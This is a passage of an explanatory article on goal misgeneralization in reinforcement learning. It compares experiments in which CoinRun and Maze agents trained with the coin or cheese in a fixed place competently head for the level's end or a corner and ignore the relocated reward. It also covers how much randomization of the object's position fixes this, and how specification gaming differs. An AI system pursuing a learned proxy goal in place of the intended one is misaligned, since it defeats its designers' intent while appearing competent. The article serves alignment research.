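# How many randomized goal positions it takes to stop game-playing agents learning a proxy goal

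## CoinRun, Maze and the problem of two goals that earn the same reward

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a program trained by reward acts competently in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. Researchers have produced it on purpose in small video games, where they control everything the program encounters in training. They usually put a rewarded object, such as a coin or a piece of cheese, in the same place in every training level. The program learns to go to that place, and it still goes there when the researchers later move the object. An obvious remedy is to move the object around during training, but published answers differ a good deal on how often, or how far, it has to move before the program learns to go to the object itself.

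### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment over a series of time steps. At each step it receives an observation, picks an action and sometimes gets a numerical reward. Nobody tells it which action was right. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, which assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. In these experiments, a neural network computes those probabilities from an image or grid that shows the state of the game. An episode is one attempt at a level, which ends when the agent succeeds, dies or runs out of time.

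Training aims for a high expected return. The return is the sum of an episode's rewards, r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) sets γ to 0.999 for CoinRun because an optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. Discounting therefore favours short routes only mildly, since a coin collected after 50 steps keeps about 95% of its value and one collected after 500 steps keeps about 61%.

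The main experiments train the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The agent plays for a while with its current policy. The algorithm then estimates whether each action led to more or less return than expected, and adjusts the network to make the better actions more probable and the worse ones less probable. It makes several passes over the same batch of play, and a clipping rule removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set proportion (20%, say) from its value during that play. One component, the actor, chooses the actions, and a second, the critic, provides the expected return by estimating how much return is still to come from a given situation. The agent gets information about the designers' intended goal only from the reward and the levels it plays.

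### The two games

OpenAI built CoinRun in 2018 to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never played. At the time, researchers commonly tested agents on the same environments they had trained them on, which OpenAI's announcement of the game, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, likened to testing on the training set. CoinRun is procedurally generated, meaning a program builds each level from a number called the seed. There are 2³² seeds, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited, and researchers can train an agent on one set of levels and test it on another.

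In CoinRun, the agent starts at the far left of the level and a single coin lies at the far right. Chasms, saws and enemies that move back and forth lie between them, and touching an obstacle kills the agent immediately. The agent earns a reward only for taking the coin. The episode ends when the agent takes the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 steps.

Cobbe and colleagues found that agents overfitted badly, learning the particulars of their training levels. With the better of their two main network designs, an agent trained on 100 levels scored about 99 out of 100 on those levels and about 67 on new ones. Training on more levels fixed this kind of failure almost completely. With 16,000 levels, the agent scored 98.0 on its training levels and 97.8 on new ones.

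*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) presented Procgen, a suite of 16 procedurally generated games that includes CoinRun and Maze. In Maze, the player is a mouse that can move up, down, left or right and earns a reward for finding the one piece of cheese. The mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25, and the original game places the cheese at random. OpenAI's original CoinRun already kept the coin at the far end of the level, but Maze had to be edited to keep the cheese in a fixed place.

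In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) modified Maze so that the cheese was in the upper right corner of every training maze. In CoinRun, they placed the coin, worth a reward of 10, against the right-hand wall during training and moved it only in the test levels.

### One level, two goals

Suppose a CoinRun level has its coin against the right-hand wall, 120 steps from the start. One policy goes to the coin wherever it is, and another ignores the coin and goes to the right-hand end of the level. Here both take the same steps and earn a discounted return of about 8.9 (10 × 0.999¹²⁰). Every quantity PPO calculates from the reward is the same for both, so nothing in the episode can favour one policy over the other.

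The intended goal is to reach the coin, which is what the agent is rewarded for in training. Reaching the right-hand end is a proxy goal, meaning a different goal that earns the same or nearly the same reward in training. There is usually more than one proxy. An agent that always finishes at the right-hand wall might be moving right, or it might be looking for a wall. Langosco and colleagues tested which by making the end wall permeable. Their agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so "move right" describes its behaviour better, even though its critic gave the highest values to positions just in front of the wall.

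Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. The levels differ in their platforms, crates, obstacles and backgrounds, but in every one the coin-seeker and the end-seeker earn the same reward for the same moves, so adding more such levels would not make the reward favor either goal.

Training on thousands of different layouts teaches an agent to dodge saws and clear chasms in layouts it has never seen. Langosco and colleagues list a diverse training environment among the preconditions of goal misgeneralization, since an agent trained without one tends to memorize sequences of moves and fails in new levels. Varying everything except the coin's position makes an agent better at reaching the end of the level, whichever goal it has learned.

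Which goal the agent learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to settle on one solution rather than another when the data leave both open. At test time, the CoinRun agent generally ignored the moved coin and carried on to the end of the level, and the mouse in Maze went to the upper right corner. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn a proxy when it is simpler than the intended goal or brings reward more often along the way, and that moving right was probably easier to learn.

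### Competent in the wrong direction

An agent can fail in a new level in two ways. In a capability failure, it plays incompetently and falls into a chasm or gets stuck against a crate. In goal misgeneralization, it plays well but ends up in the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues measured the two separately in CoinRun. They counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck in the training environments. They tested for goal misgeneralization in levels with randomly placed coins, and counted it when the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level.

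"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" also gives a formal definition, which compares how probable an agent's path is under a mixture of goal-directed policies and under a mixture of "devices", policies that map observations to actions without pursuing a goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the test reward is low and the path is more probable under the goal-directed mixture. In a 20×20 grid world, small enough for the calculation, a policy that walked to the old goal position was rated goal-directed with probability 0.9999, compared with 0.07 for one that wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting square. The paper acknowledges that the definition is hard to use beyond such toy cases because the calculation quickly becomes intractable. In CoinRun and Maze, the evidence is the agents' behaviour and a plausible guess at the proxy goal.

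The distinction matters for the choice of remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a model of how the world works and a separate, biased model of what is rewarding. Improving the world model would probably reduce capability failures, but it could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

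*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this failure from specification gaming, in which designers write a flawed reward and the agent exploits the flaw. CoinRun's reward has no such flaw. The agent earns it if and only if it collects the coin, a point that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also makes with this game. The agent could learn the wrong goal because no training level made the reward depend on the coin rather than the end wall.

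### Levels that tell the goals apart

The remedy therefore needs levels where the two goals earn different rewards. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a level as non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal scores more than a chosen amount C below the best possible on the intended goal. The distinguishing share, α, is the fraction of training levels that are distinguishing.

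This definition depends partly on discounting. Suppose the proxy goal is to reach the corner of a maze. If the cheese is in that corner, the level is non-distinguishing. Earlier rewards count for more, so the best policy for the proxy goal takes a shortest path to the corner, which is also a shortest path to the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere within reach, the level is distinguishing, because a mouse can go straight to the corner and stay there until time runs out, which is optimal for the proxy goal but earns no reward for reaching the cheese.

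Suppose a CoinRun agent trains on 100 levels, and in 2 of them the coin is on a high platform away from the quickest route, so α is 0.02. Without discounting, a perfect coin-seeker averages a reward of 10 per level, while an agent that always runs to the end and never touches the platform averages 9.8. Training favours the intended goal only through this difference of 0.2.

Randomizing the coin's position in 2% of levels can give an α below 0.02, because a random position may not separate the two goals. The coin may land back beside the end wall. In the grid mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the cheese may also land behind walls that the mouse cannot pass, in which case every policy earns zero and the agent learns nothing from the level. The researchers point out that such levels make the effective α slightly lower than its stated value.

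A coin lying in the agent's path is a subtler case. At least one optimal route to the end jumps over it, so the level is distinguishing by the definition. Yet an agent that runs along the ground will hit the coin by accident and collect the full reward while pursuing the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the longer term "possibly distinguishing" because such a level penalizes some proxy-seeking policies but may not penalize the one the agent has learned.

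| Position of the coin | Reward for a coin-seeker | Reward for an agent that runs to the end | Distinguishing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the end wall | 10 | 10 | No |
| On a platform off the route | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| On the ground along the route | 10 | 10 if it runs into the coin, 0 if it jumps over | Yes, but some agents escape the penalty |

Accidents of this kind affect the tests as well as the training. An agent that ignores coins still collects some of them, so its success rate in levels with randomly placed coins is above zero. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often a policy would hit a coin that it treated as invisible, and they plotted their agents' results against that baseline.

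### Two ways to move the object

Langosco and colleagues varied the object's position in two ways. In CoinRun, they left the coin in its usual place in most levels and placed it randomly in the others. Randomizing it in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure. In Maze, they varied the cheese's position in every level, drawing it from a region around the upper right corner. The region had to become quite large before the mouse stopped relying on location.

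The distinguishing share, α, works well for CoinRun, where it rises roughly in step with the fraction of levels that have a random coin, but it works badly for Maze. Once the region where the cheese can appear covers more than a few squares, the cheese is seldom in the corner square, so most training levels are distinguishing by the strict definition. But a mouse that heads for the corner and then looks around will often find the cheese close by. If the detour adds ten steps, the mouse loses about 1% of the reward at a discount factor of 0.999. A training set can therefore have a high α even though an agent pursuing the proxy goal loses very little reward, and there is no direct way to convert the size of a cheese region into a percentage of random coins.

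## CoinRun with random coins in 2% of levels or more

The 2% figure comes from a series of CoinRun agents that Langosco and colleagues trained to find out how consistently the failure appears. They varied how often the coin appeared in a random place during training, then tested every agent in levels where the coin's position was always random. Their graph covers rates from 0% to 20%, but they single out only 0% and 2% in the text. They write that goal generalization is "greatly improved" at 2%, and that more randomization helps.

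### What 2% amounts to in training

Each agent trained with PPO on 100,000 levels at the game's hard setting, for 200 million time steps. One run took about 30 hours on a V100, a graphics processor built for data centres. The network followed the design of IMPALA, an earlier reinforcement learning system. A stack of layers picks out visual patterns in the game image and passes the result to both the actor and the critic. Langosco and colleagues left out IMPALA's recurrent parts, which carry information from one time step to the next, and showed the agent only the current image. The agent therefore has no memory of passing a coin, so if it turns back, something in the current image must have prompted it.

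The training setup also gave agents a small bonus for keeping their choice of actions varied. An agent that usually runs right will therefore still sometimes jump onto a platform and touch a coin it was not heading for. These accidents are useful because an agent can only learn that an out-of-place coin brings a reward by touching one.

At a rate of 2%, about 2,000 of the 100,000 levels have a random coin. If the 200 million time steps are spread evenly, each level gets 2,000 steps. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that a good run takes between 50 and 500 steps, so the agent would attempt each level about 4 to 40 times, and would make about 8,000 to 80,000 attempts at levels with random coins. The real number could lie outside this range, because some attempts end early in a death and others run to the time limit.

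Adding random coins to training also changes what the test measures. In their other experiments, Langosco and colleagues kept the altered levels out of training, so the agent first saw them in the test. In this one, every agent trained at a rate above 0% had already trained on levels like those in the test. A low failure rate shows that such an agent can handle coins placed at random as in training, but it is weaker evidence about other arrangements, such as levels where the coin is always behind the starting point.

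### Two failures, counted in different levels

Langosco and colleagues counted capability failures in the training levels and goal misgeneralization in test levels with random coins. The two curves on their graph therefore describe different sets of levels and cannot be added to get an overall failure rate.

In a test level, an agent can take the coin, run past it to the end of the level, or die or get stuck on the way. Only running past the coin counts as goal misgeneralization, so the rate of goal misgeneralization can fall even if the agent collects no more coins. Suppose agents A and B each take the coin in 60 of 100 test levels. Agent A runs past it in 30 and dies in 10, while agent B runs past it in 10 and dies in 30. Agent B's rate of goal misgeneralization is then a third of agent A's.

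A comment on an earlier account of the experiment gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. The account, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), appeared on the online forum LessWrong when the group still called goal misgeneralization "objective robustness failure". A commenter, adamShimi, noticed that capability failures in the graph became more frequent as random coins became more common, and guessed that a few random coins might teach an agent that running right is not enough, without making it competent at the harder task of finding the coin.

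That account presents both outcomes as results from levels with random coins, whereas the 2022 paper says that capability failures were measured in the training levels. A rise in capability failures would be easy to understand in levels with random coins, since an agent that leaves the main route for a coin has more jumps to make and more enemies to get past. It would be more surprising in the training levels, because the coin is still usually at the end. But the training levels also change along the graph, and at a rate of 20%, one in five has a random coin.

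Extra deaths probably explain only a small part of the improvement. For deaths alone to cut goal misgeneralization to a third of its earlier rate, the agent would have to die or get stuck in two-thirds of the levels where it used to run past the coin. Nobody in the discussion describes that many failures, and Langosco and colleagues attribute the improvement to agents learning to pursue the coin. The coin-collection rate in the test levels would show which explanation is right, but the text does not give it.

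### Coins collected by accident

Langosco and colleagues compared their agents with a policy that treats the coin as invisible. Such a policy still hits some coins by accident, so its failure rate is below 100%. Without this baseline, a reader might take a failure rate of 40% to mean that the agent was going for the coin in the other 60% of levels.

Even the agents trained with no random coins ran past the coin less often than the invisible-coin baseline, which represents a policy that ignores the coin. One possible reason is that they were slightly attracted to the coin. Every successful training run had ended at a coin, so seeing one might draw them a little off course even though they mostly ran right. Another is that a coin in an unfamiliar place confused them, so that they died or got stuck more often, which also lowers the rate of goal misgeneralization. The rate alone is not enough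 to tell these explanations apart. In either case, the effect of random coins is better measured against the 0% agents than against the baseline, since part of the gap to the baseline existed before any randomization.

A separate run of the 0% condition gives an idea of how often an agent gets the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps with the coin always on the right. They then tested it on 50,000 new levels with random coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, though it did not seem to be trying to. In one level, it reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it while the coin was in plain view behind the agent.

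Armstrong and colleagues compared this agent with a crude one that switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. The crude agent got the coin 55.50% of the time. The "+3.63%" they report for the trained agent is the difference between the two agents' scores in percentage points. With 50,000 test levels, the chance error in the trained agent's score is about 0.2 points, so the difference is unlikely to come from the choice of levels. But they describe only one trained agent, and another training run might have scored differently.

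Armstrong and colleagues think the extra 3.63 points plausibly come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. Their comparison cannot rule out that the coin slightly attracts the trained agent, because the crude agent lacks both the trained agent's skill and any interest in coins. The invisible-coin baseline is better in this respect because it is meant to isolate the effect of ignoring the coin. Armstrong and colleagues also note that their score is quite different from the one in the earlier paper's graph. One of that paper's authors confirmed to them that the two groups had used different baselines, and considered the new scoring method reasonable.

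An agent that gets the coin in 59% of random-coin levels without looking for it misses it in the other 41%. If coins in training land in similar places, and 2% of training levels have random coins, an agent that runs right will miss the reward in about 0.8% of all training levels (2% × 41%). This slightly overestimates the reward lost by ignoring the coin, because some of the misses are deaths that a coin-seeking agent might also have suffered.

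But these levels take up a disproportionate share of the training time. Reaching the wall does not end an episode, so an agent that has missed the coin can keep jumping there until the 1,000-step limit. If an ordinary level takes 120 steps and the agent reaches that limit in 0.8% of levels, those levels account for about 6% of all its time steps. The agent spends much of that time jumping at the wall without reward, which gives it little chance to learn the coin's value.

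### How much 2% improves matters

The text of the 2022 paper gives no failure rate for any point on the graph. The only numerical estimate available seems to be from one reader, adamShimi, who commented on the account by jbkjr and Langosco that 2% random coins divided the frequency of the failure by three. The estimate comes from an earlier version of the graph, and none of the researchers replied to it in the thread. If it is about right, that would be a large improvement for so few altered levels, but the agent would still run past the coin a third as often as one trained with no random coins. In their list of contributions, Langosco and colleagues claim only that more diverse training may alleviate goal misgeneralization.

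How much randomization is enough depends on how much failure one is willing to accept. If a two-thirds reduction is enough, the threshold is at most 2%. Nearly eliminating the failure may take a higher rate, since more randomization continued to help. The text reports no result between 0% and 2%, so most of the drop could already have happened at 0.1%, or only just before 2%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have since tested shares below 1%, but in grid mazes, and no later CoinRun study appears to have filled the gap.

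It is also unclear how many agents each point represents. In the conference version, Langosco and colleagues describe the failures in their experiments as consistent across ten random seeds, but in a later version they write "multiple" seeds. A random seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the network's starting values. The remark about seeds concerns agents that learned the wrong goal, and neither version gives the number of seeds at each rate of randomization. Training ten agents at each of ten rates would have taken about 3,000 GPU hours, so the researchers may well have trained fewer. If each point is a single agent, the exact size of the drop at 2% could be partly due to luck. Luck is less likely to explain the whole pattern, since they describe the failure as becoming less common as training became more varied.

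In the same comment, adamShimi was puzzled that so few random coins were enough. "Move right" is a much simpler rule than "find the coin", so one might expect an agent to need many examples before it switched. adamShimi suggested that fewer well-chosen examples might suffice when the proxy is nearly as complicated as the intended goal, but noted that CoinRun did not obviously fit this idea. Maze does not fit it well either. Finding the upper right corner of a maze is already fairly complicated, yet a small cheese region did not stop the mouse from relying on location. The comparison is loose because the two experiments moved the object in different ways.

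### What the agents were heading for

Failure rates show how often an agent misses the coin, but not what it heads for instead. Langosco and colleagues tested agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level. The actor had apparently learned a direction, since it ran through the permeable wall, while the critic had learned something closer to a location, just in front of the wall.

The policy and the critic can learn different goals even though they share the same visual layers. jbkjr and Langosco point out that the agent does not use the critic's estimate to choose its actions. In normal levels, running right leads to the wall and the wall is next to the coin, so the difference does not lower the agent's reward and training does not tend to remove it.

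The evidence is mixed on whether the coin affects the critic's value estimate. In an earlier study of a CoinRun network, the critic seemed to assign value to the coin in ordinary levels. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with random coins, the coin generally no longer had any positive value. In a single run they tracked, the critic's estimate rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall than when it came near the coin. They thought it plausible but not certain that the coin had any effect.

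Jacob Hilton, one of the researchers behind the earlier study, replied that the network had trained on the original CoinRun, while the random-coin levels came from the slightly different Procgen version. The network therefore faced a change in the game's appearance as well as a misplaced coin, which might partly explain its lack of response to the coin. He also noted that the group had used the random-coin levels both to choose which of the network's internal features to examine and to measure how much those features mattered. The selection could have missed a coin feature that was weaker in those levels but still had some influence on the critic.

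Langosco and colleagues later published maps of how much the critic's estimate would change if each pixel changed slightly. The end wall stood out in both the training and the test levels, while the coin, enemies and saws stood out only occasionally. They concluded that the wall mattered more to the critic than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat. This fits the finding that agents trained without random coins missed fewer coins than the invisible-coin baseline. The support is only indirect because the maps describe the critic, and the actor steers the agent.

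They report neither the permeable-wall test nor the test of the critic for agents trained with random coins. The agent trained at 2% may therefore have learned to go to the coin wherever it was, or it may still have run right by default and learned to turn aside when a coin was close. Either policy would collect many more coins than the 0% agent and lower the rate of goal misgeneralization. A level with a permeable end wall and a coin some distance behind the agent could help to distinguish the two policies. If the agent ran through the wall with the coin in view, it would still be running right by default.

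### Random coins without a reward

In the sweep, the agent learned from random coins because they gave a reward. Armstrong and colleagues tried to use random-coin levels that gave none. Their method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), first trains the agent in normal levels, where the coin is on the right and brings a reward. The agent then explores 50 levels with random coins, moving mainly right, and saves the images from the first 50 time steps. ACE compares these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produces two guesses about what the reward was for. In this experiment, one guess corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

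There are two ways to continue from there. A "prudent" agent tries to maximize the average of the two guesses, and so aims for both goals. Alternatively, a person looks at two images, one typical of a high score under each guess, and picks the one that shows the intended goal. The agent then trains for another 100,000 time steps in random-coin levels, using the chosen guess in place of a real reward. Armstrong and colleagues compared both agents with the standard one and the crude right-mover in random-coin levels:

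| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above the crude right-mover |
|---|---|---|
| Crude right-mover | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent after a person's choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The paper calls the last result a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent, which is true of the margins in the right-hand column. The ACE agent gets the coin in about 72 of every 100 levels, compared with about 59 for the standard agent. Its behaviour supports the claim that it was pursuing the coin. In the level where the standard agent kept jumping against the wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin. In another, the standard agent stayed on the left, away from some monsters, while the ACE agent jumped straight to a coin near them, ending the level before the monsters could reach it.

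These scores warrant caution, partly because two of the paper's five authors were at Aligned AI, a company with a commercial interest in a good result. The paper describes ACE as proprietary and does not explain how the algorithm arrives at its two guesses, so other researchers cannot repeat the most important step from the paper alone. The paper also does not include an agent trained with rewarded random coins. Without one, it is hard to know how many of the remaining coins a good agent could have reached, or whether ACE does better than putting random coins in 2% of the training levels.

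ACE's result does not show that the threshold is as low as 50 levels in a training set of 100,000, or 0.05%. A person told the agent which goal was right, and the agent then did all of its extra training in levels with random coins. In the sweep by Langosco and colleagues, the agent had to learn the right goal from rewards without being told, and the levels that could teach it were a small part of its training.

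## CoinRun with coins confined to the right-hand fifth of the level

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind repeated Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment, but varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level instead of how many training levels had a randomly placed coin. Agents trained only with coins in the last fifth of the level still found coins anywhere in the level.

### Moving the coin along the level

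Shah and colleagues modified the game so that they could set the coin's horizontal position as a percentage of the level's length. The coin falls from that position until it lands on something solid. The program picks the position uniformly at random from a range that runs from a chosen starting point to the far end of the level in steps of 10%, so a range that starts at 50% has six possible positions. They could train an agent on one range and test it on another.

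By this description, a coin in the rightmost 20% lies at 80%, 90% or 100% of the level's length. If the three positions are equally likely, about a third of the training levels still have the coin at the end. In the rest of the levels, it would be 6 or 12 squares short of the end if the level were 60 squares long.

The group trained its agents with V-MPO, an algorithm broadly similar to PPO. Unlike the network Langosco and colleagues used, this one had a recurrent component, an LSTM, so the agent could remember a coin it had run past. The agents trained on the first 10⁸ − 1 generated levels, about a thousand times as many as in the earlier experiment, and were tested on levels later in the sequence.

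Each run lasted up to 500,000 network updates. This is hard to compare with the earlier experiment's 200 million time steps, because the number of time steps per update depends on settings that the group took from work on Atari games and did not list. They trained agents with ten random seeds. For each seed, they kept the version of the agent with the highest mean reward in periodic evaluations and tested it in 1,000 episodes.

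The paper does not specify which levels the periodic evaluations used, so choosing the best version could have inflated the results. This would have happened if the evaluations included coins elsewhere in the level, because the choice would then have favoured agents that already extrapolated. If the evaluations used the same coin positions as training, the choice favoured agents that were good at the training task, which is harmless here.

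### What the agents scored

The score is the average reward per episode, with 10 for reaching the coin, so a score of 7 means the agent got the coin in 70% of episodes. The text on the 2% sweep omits this coin-collection rate, which extra deaths cannot improve. But the score does not distinguish an agent that died from one that ran past the coin, since both earn nothing.

Shah and colleagues present the scores in a heat map of training ranges against test ranges. An agent trained with the coin always at the end did badly when the range of test positions widened. When the coin was in the middle of the level, the agent typically ignored it and ran to the end. Agents trained with a wider range became robust to changes in the coin's position. The researchers conclude that even mild variety in training was enough for agents to learn the intended goal.

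The heat map's caption is inconsistent about its axes. It labels the horizontal axis as the training range but places the agent trained with a fixed coin in the top row, which implies that the training range is on the vertical axis. The written conclusions do not depend on this, but a reader who wants a single score has to decide which axis is which. Swapping them would make the score of an agent trained on a narrow range and tested on a wide one look like the score of an agent trained on a wide range and tested on a narrow one, which is a much easier test.

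A score of around 7 out of 10 would be weak evidence that the 20% agent extrapolates. Suppose the test coins are spread evenly over 11 positions from 0% to 100%, three of which are also training positions for this agent. Armstrong and colleagues found that an agent with no apparent interest in coins got them in about 59% of random-coin levels. If the 20% agent always took the coin at its three training positions and hit coins by accident at that rate elsewhere, it would score about 7 (3/11 × 10 + 8/11 × 5.9) without extrapolating. This estimate is rough because the accident rate may differ in the modified game.

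The group gives the 20% range as an example that worked, so a narrower range might also have worked. Positions in this setup are 10% apart, so the narrowest possible variation puts the coin either at the end of the level or a tenth of the level before it.

### Hiding the coin

Shah and colleagues also tested the agent trained with a fixed coin in levels where the coin was invisible but still gave a reward. It earned nearly the same reward as when it could see the coin, so they concluded that it was hitting coins by chance on its way to the end. This comparison is cleaner than one between a trained agent and a crude right-mover, because only the coin's visibility changes, not the agent's skill.

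The result may also help explain why the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained without random coins ran past fewer coins than the invisible-coin baseline. If a visible coin strongly attracted an agent, the agent should earn noticeably more when it can see the coin, but DeepMind's agent did not. Confusion at a misplaced coin fits better, because an agent earns zero whether it dies or runs past the coin. However, the two groups trained different networks with different algorithms, so the explanation may be different for the earlier agents.

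The paper describes the invisible-coin test only for the agent trained with a fixed coin. The same test would have been informative for the 20% agent, because a drop in reward to the accidental level when the coin disappeared would mean the agent had been guided by seeing it. If the reward stayed high, the agent might instead have learned to search levels more thoroughly.

### The videos

The project website of Shah and colleagues has videos of both agents in levels where the coin could be anywhere. The first agent, trained with the coin in a fixed position, dodges monsters and obstacles but goes to the end of the level instead of picking up the coin. The episode eventually times out with zero reward. The failure is easy to classify because the agent has survived the whole level and has plenty of time left to turn back. It also has memory, so it need not forget a coin once the coin leaves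 the screen.

The second agent trained with the coin in the rightmost 20% of the level. It goes to the coin wherever the coin is, and it still avoids monsters and obstacles. This makes the thorough-search explanation less likely, though the website doesn't report how often each behaviour occurs.

The group labels the clips on the main page as cherry-picked and links to a separate set of randomly selected clips for each agent. The random clips give a better idea of what is typical, since cherry-picked ones show only that a behaviour can happen. The descriptions of the two sets are almost identical, but the first agent hits some coins by accident, so a time-out with no reward probably describes its usual failure and not every random clip.

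### Why 20% and 2% cannot be compared directly

The 2% in the earlier experiment is the share of levels in which the coin is away from the end, while the 20% here is how far from the end the coin can be, as a share of the level's length. Any training set can be described by both measures.

| | 2% setting of Langosco and colleagues | 20% setting of Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels with a relocated coin | About 2% | About 67%, if the three positions are equally likely |
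| Where a relocated coin can be | Any accessible place | A tenth or a fifth of the level before the end |
| Coins in the left half of training levels | About 1% of levels, if positions are evenly spread | None |
| What a random-coin test requires | Using something rare in training | Using coins in places where training never had them |
| Main measure | Rate of running past the coin | Average reward |

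The 20% setting has a relocated coin in over 30 times as many levels as the 2% setting, so by that measure it is by far the stronger intervention. An agent also loses more reward by ignoring the coin in the 20% setting. At the accident rate from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent that always runs to the end would miss the reward in about 27% of training levels in the 20% setting (67% × 41%), compared with about 0.8% in the 2% setting. Coins near the end may be easier or harder to hit by accident, but not by enough to close this gap.

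The order reverses when the agents are ranked by the variety of coin positions they saw in training. The 2% agent had some training with coins placed all along the level, so the test involves something it has occasionally been rewarded for. The 20% agent never saw a coin in the middle of a level, so its success is better evidence that an agent can carry the intended goal into new situations. The 2% result is better evidence that a small number of examples can change what an agent learns.

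Neither group combined the two restrictions. If only 2% of training levels had coins in the right-hand fifth, the agent would have few examples and would also have to extrapolate from them. Each intervention succeeded separately, but those results do not show that placing the coin slightly out of position in a handful of levels would be enough to stop the agent learning a proxy goal.

### Why the agent might extrapolate

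Shah and colleagues showed that the agent extrapolates but did not test why, so any explanation is conjecture. The most obvious explanation is that running to the end misses the coin in a good share of training levels, which gives the agent a strong and frequent incentive to respond to the coin itself. This would explain why it stops relying on the end of the level, but not fully why it also responds to coins in the middle, because an agent that went for coins only in the last fifth would get just as much reward in training.

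The training levels are therefore consistent with two goals, as they were when the coin never moved. The agent could learn to get the coin wherever it is, or to run right and look for coins only near the end. Which goal it learns depends on its inductive bias, which this time favours the intended one.

CoinRun's display may help the agent learn to go for coins anywhere in the level. The image normally follows the agent and shows only the nearby part of the level, so a coin a few steps ahead looks much the same a third of the way along as it does near the end. The network's visual layers also apply the same pattern detectors across the whole image. Going for any coin is probably a simpler rule than going only for coins near the end, which would require the agent to also use some sign of how far it had come, such as the end wall coming into view. Its memory might have let it track the distance,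 but nothing in training rewarded it for doing so.

The extrapolation is also easier than "anywhere in the level" suggests. The agent always starts at the far left, so the coin is ahead of it wherever it is placed. The agent can head right as it did in training and turn aside when a coin appears. In a maze, a new cheese position may require a different turn at the start, and an agent that trained with the cheese near one corner does not extrapolate as well.

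Memory, the training algorithm and the much larger supply of levels may each have contributed, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. Training the memoryless PPO agent of Langosco and colleagues on levels with coins confined to the right-hand fifth would show whether the result depends on these choices.

In another experiment in the same paper, training on part of a range was also enough. In Monster Gridworld, an agent on a 14×14 grid earns a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. Shields are useful only while monsters remain. Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so agents trained on 25-step episodes learned to collect shields and kept doing so after the monsters were gone, which left them with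 fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to those trained on 200.

The 100-step agents had already encountered a grid without monsters, the situation that separates the two goals, so they only had to keep doing the right thing for longer. The CoinRun agents had likewise encountered levels where the coin was not at the end, and had to apply what they learned over a greater distance. In both cases, the researchers knew which feature to vary. Shah and colleagues regard the need to know this as the main difficulty with using more diverse training data as a general remedy, because designers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of variation before deploying a system.

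## Maze with the cheese in a widening corner region

Varying the object's position by a short distance during training worked less well in Maze than in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese placed at random in upper-right corner regions of different sizes, then tested them in mazes where it could be anywhere. Agents trained on larger regions did better, but the researchers report that the agent "still uses location as a proxy until the region is quite large". They found it somewhat surprising that the mouse kept heading for the corner even though the cheese was not always exactly there during training.

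### What the sweep measured

The caption to their graph gives region sizes from 1 to 16 without a unit. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which studies the trained networks, shows that the sizes are side lengths. For a network of size n, the cheese was on a random free square among the top-right n×n squares of the maze. If the sizes were numbers of squares instead, the largest region would be only a 4×4 block, and "quite large" would mean something rather small. The paper lists 15 networks, with n from 1 to 15, and does not mention a sixteenth.

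The rest of the training followed the CoinRun experiment. The mouse starts in the bottom left corner, diagonally opposite the region. It earns a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. The network receives an image of the whole maze at every step, so the cheese is always in view, while the coin in CoinRun can go out of view.

The graph shows performance in the fully randomized mazes. Unlike the CoinRun sweep, it has no separate curve for capability failures, so getting stuck in a dead end lowers an agent's measured performance as much as running to the corner. Langosco and colleagues attribute the poor results to reliance on location, which fits the behaviour they describe for the agent trained with the cheese in a fixed position. But they do not put a number on "quite large", so the sweep provides no specific threshold, such as 8×8 or 12×12.

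Mini and colleagues studied a set of networks with only one for each region size. If the graph uses the same set, a dip or jump at one size could be due to luck in a single training run. The general improvement is more trustworthy because it appears across the whole range of sizes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later tested corner regions in their own grid mazes.

### Why moving the cheese in most levels changes so little

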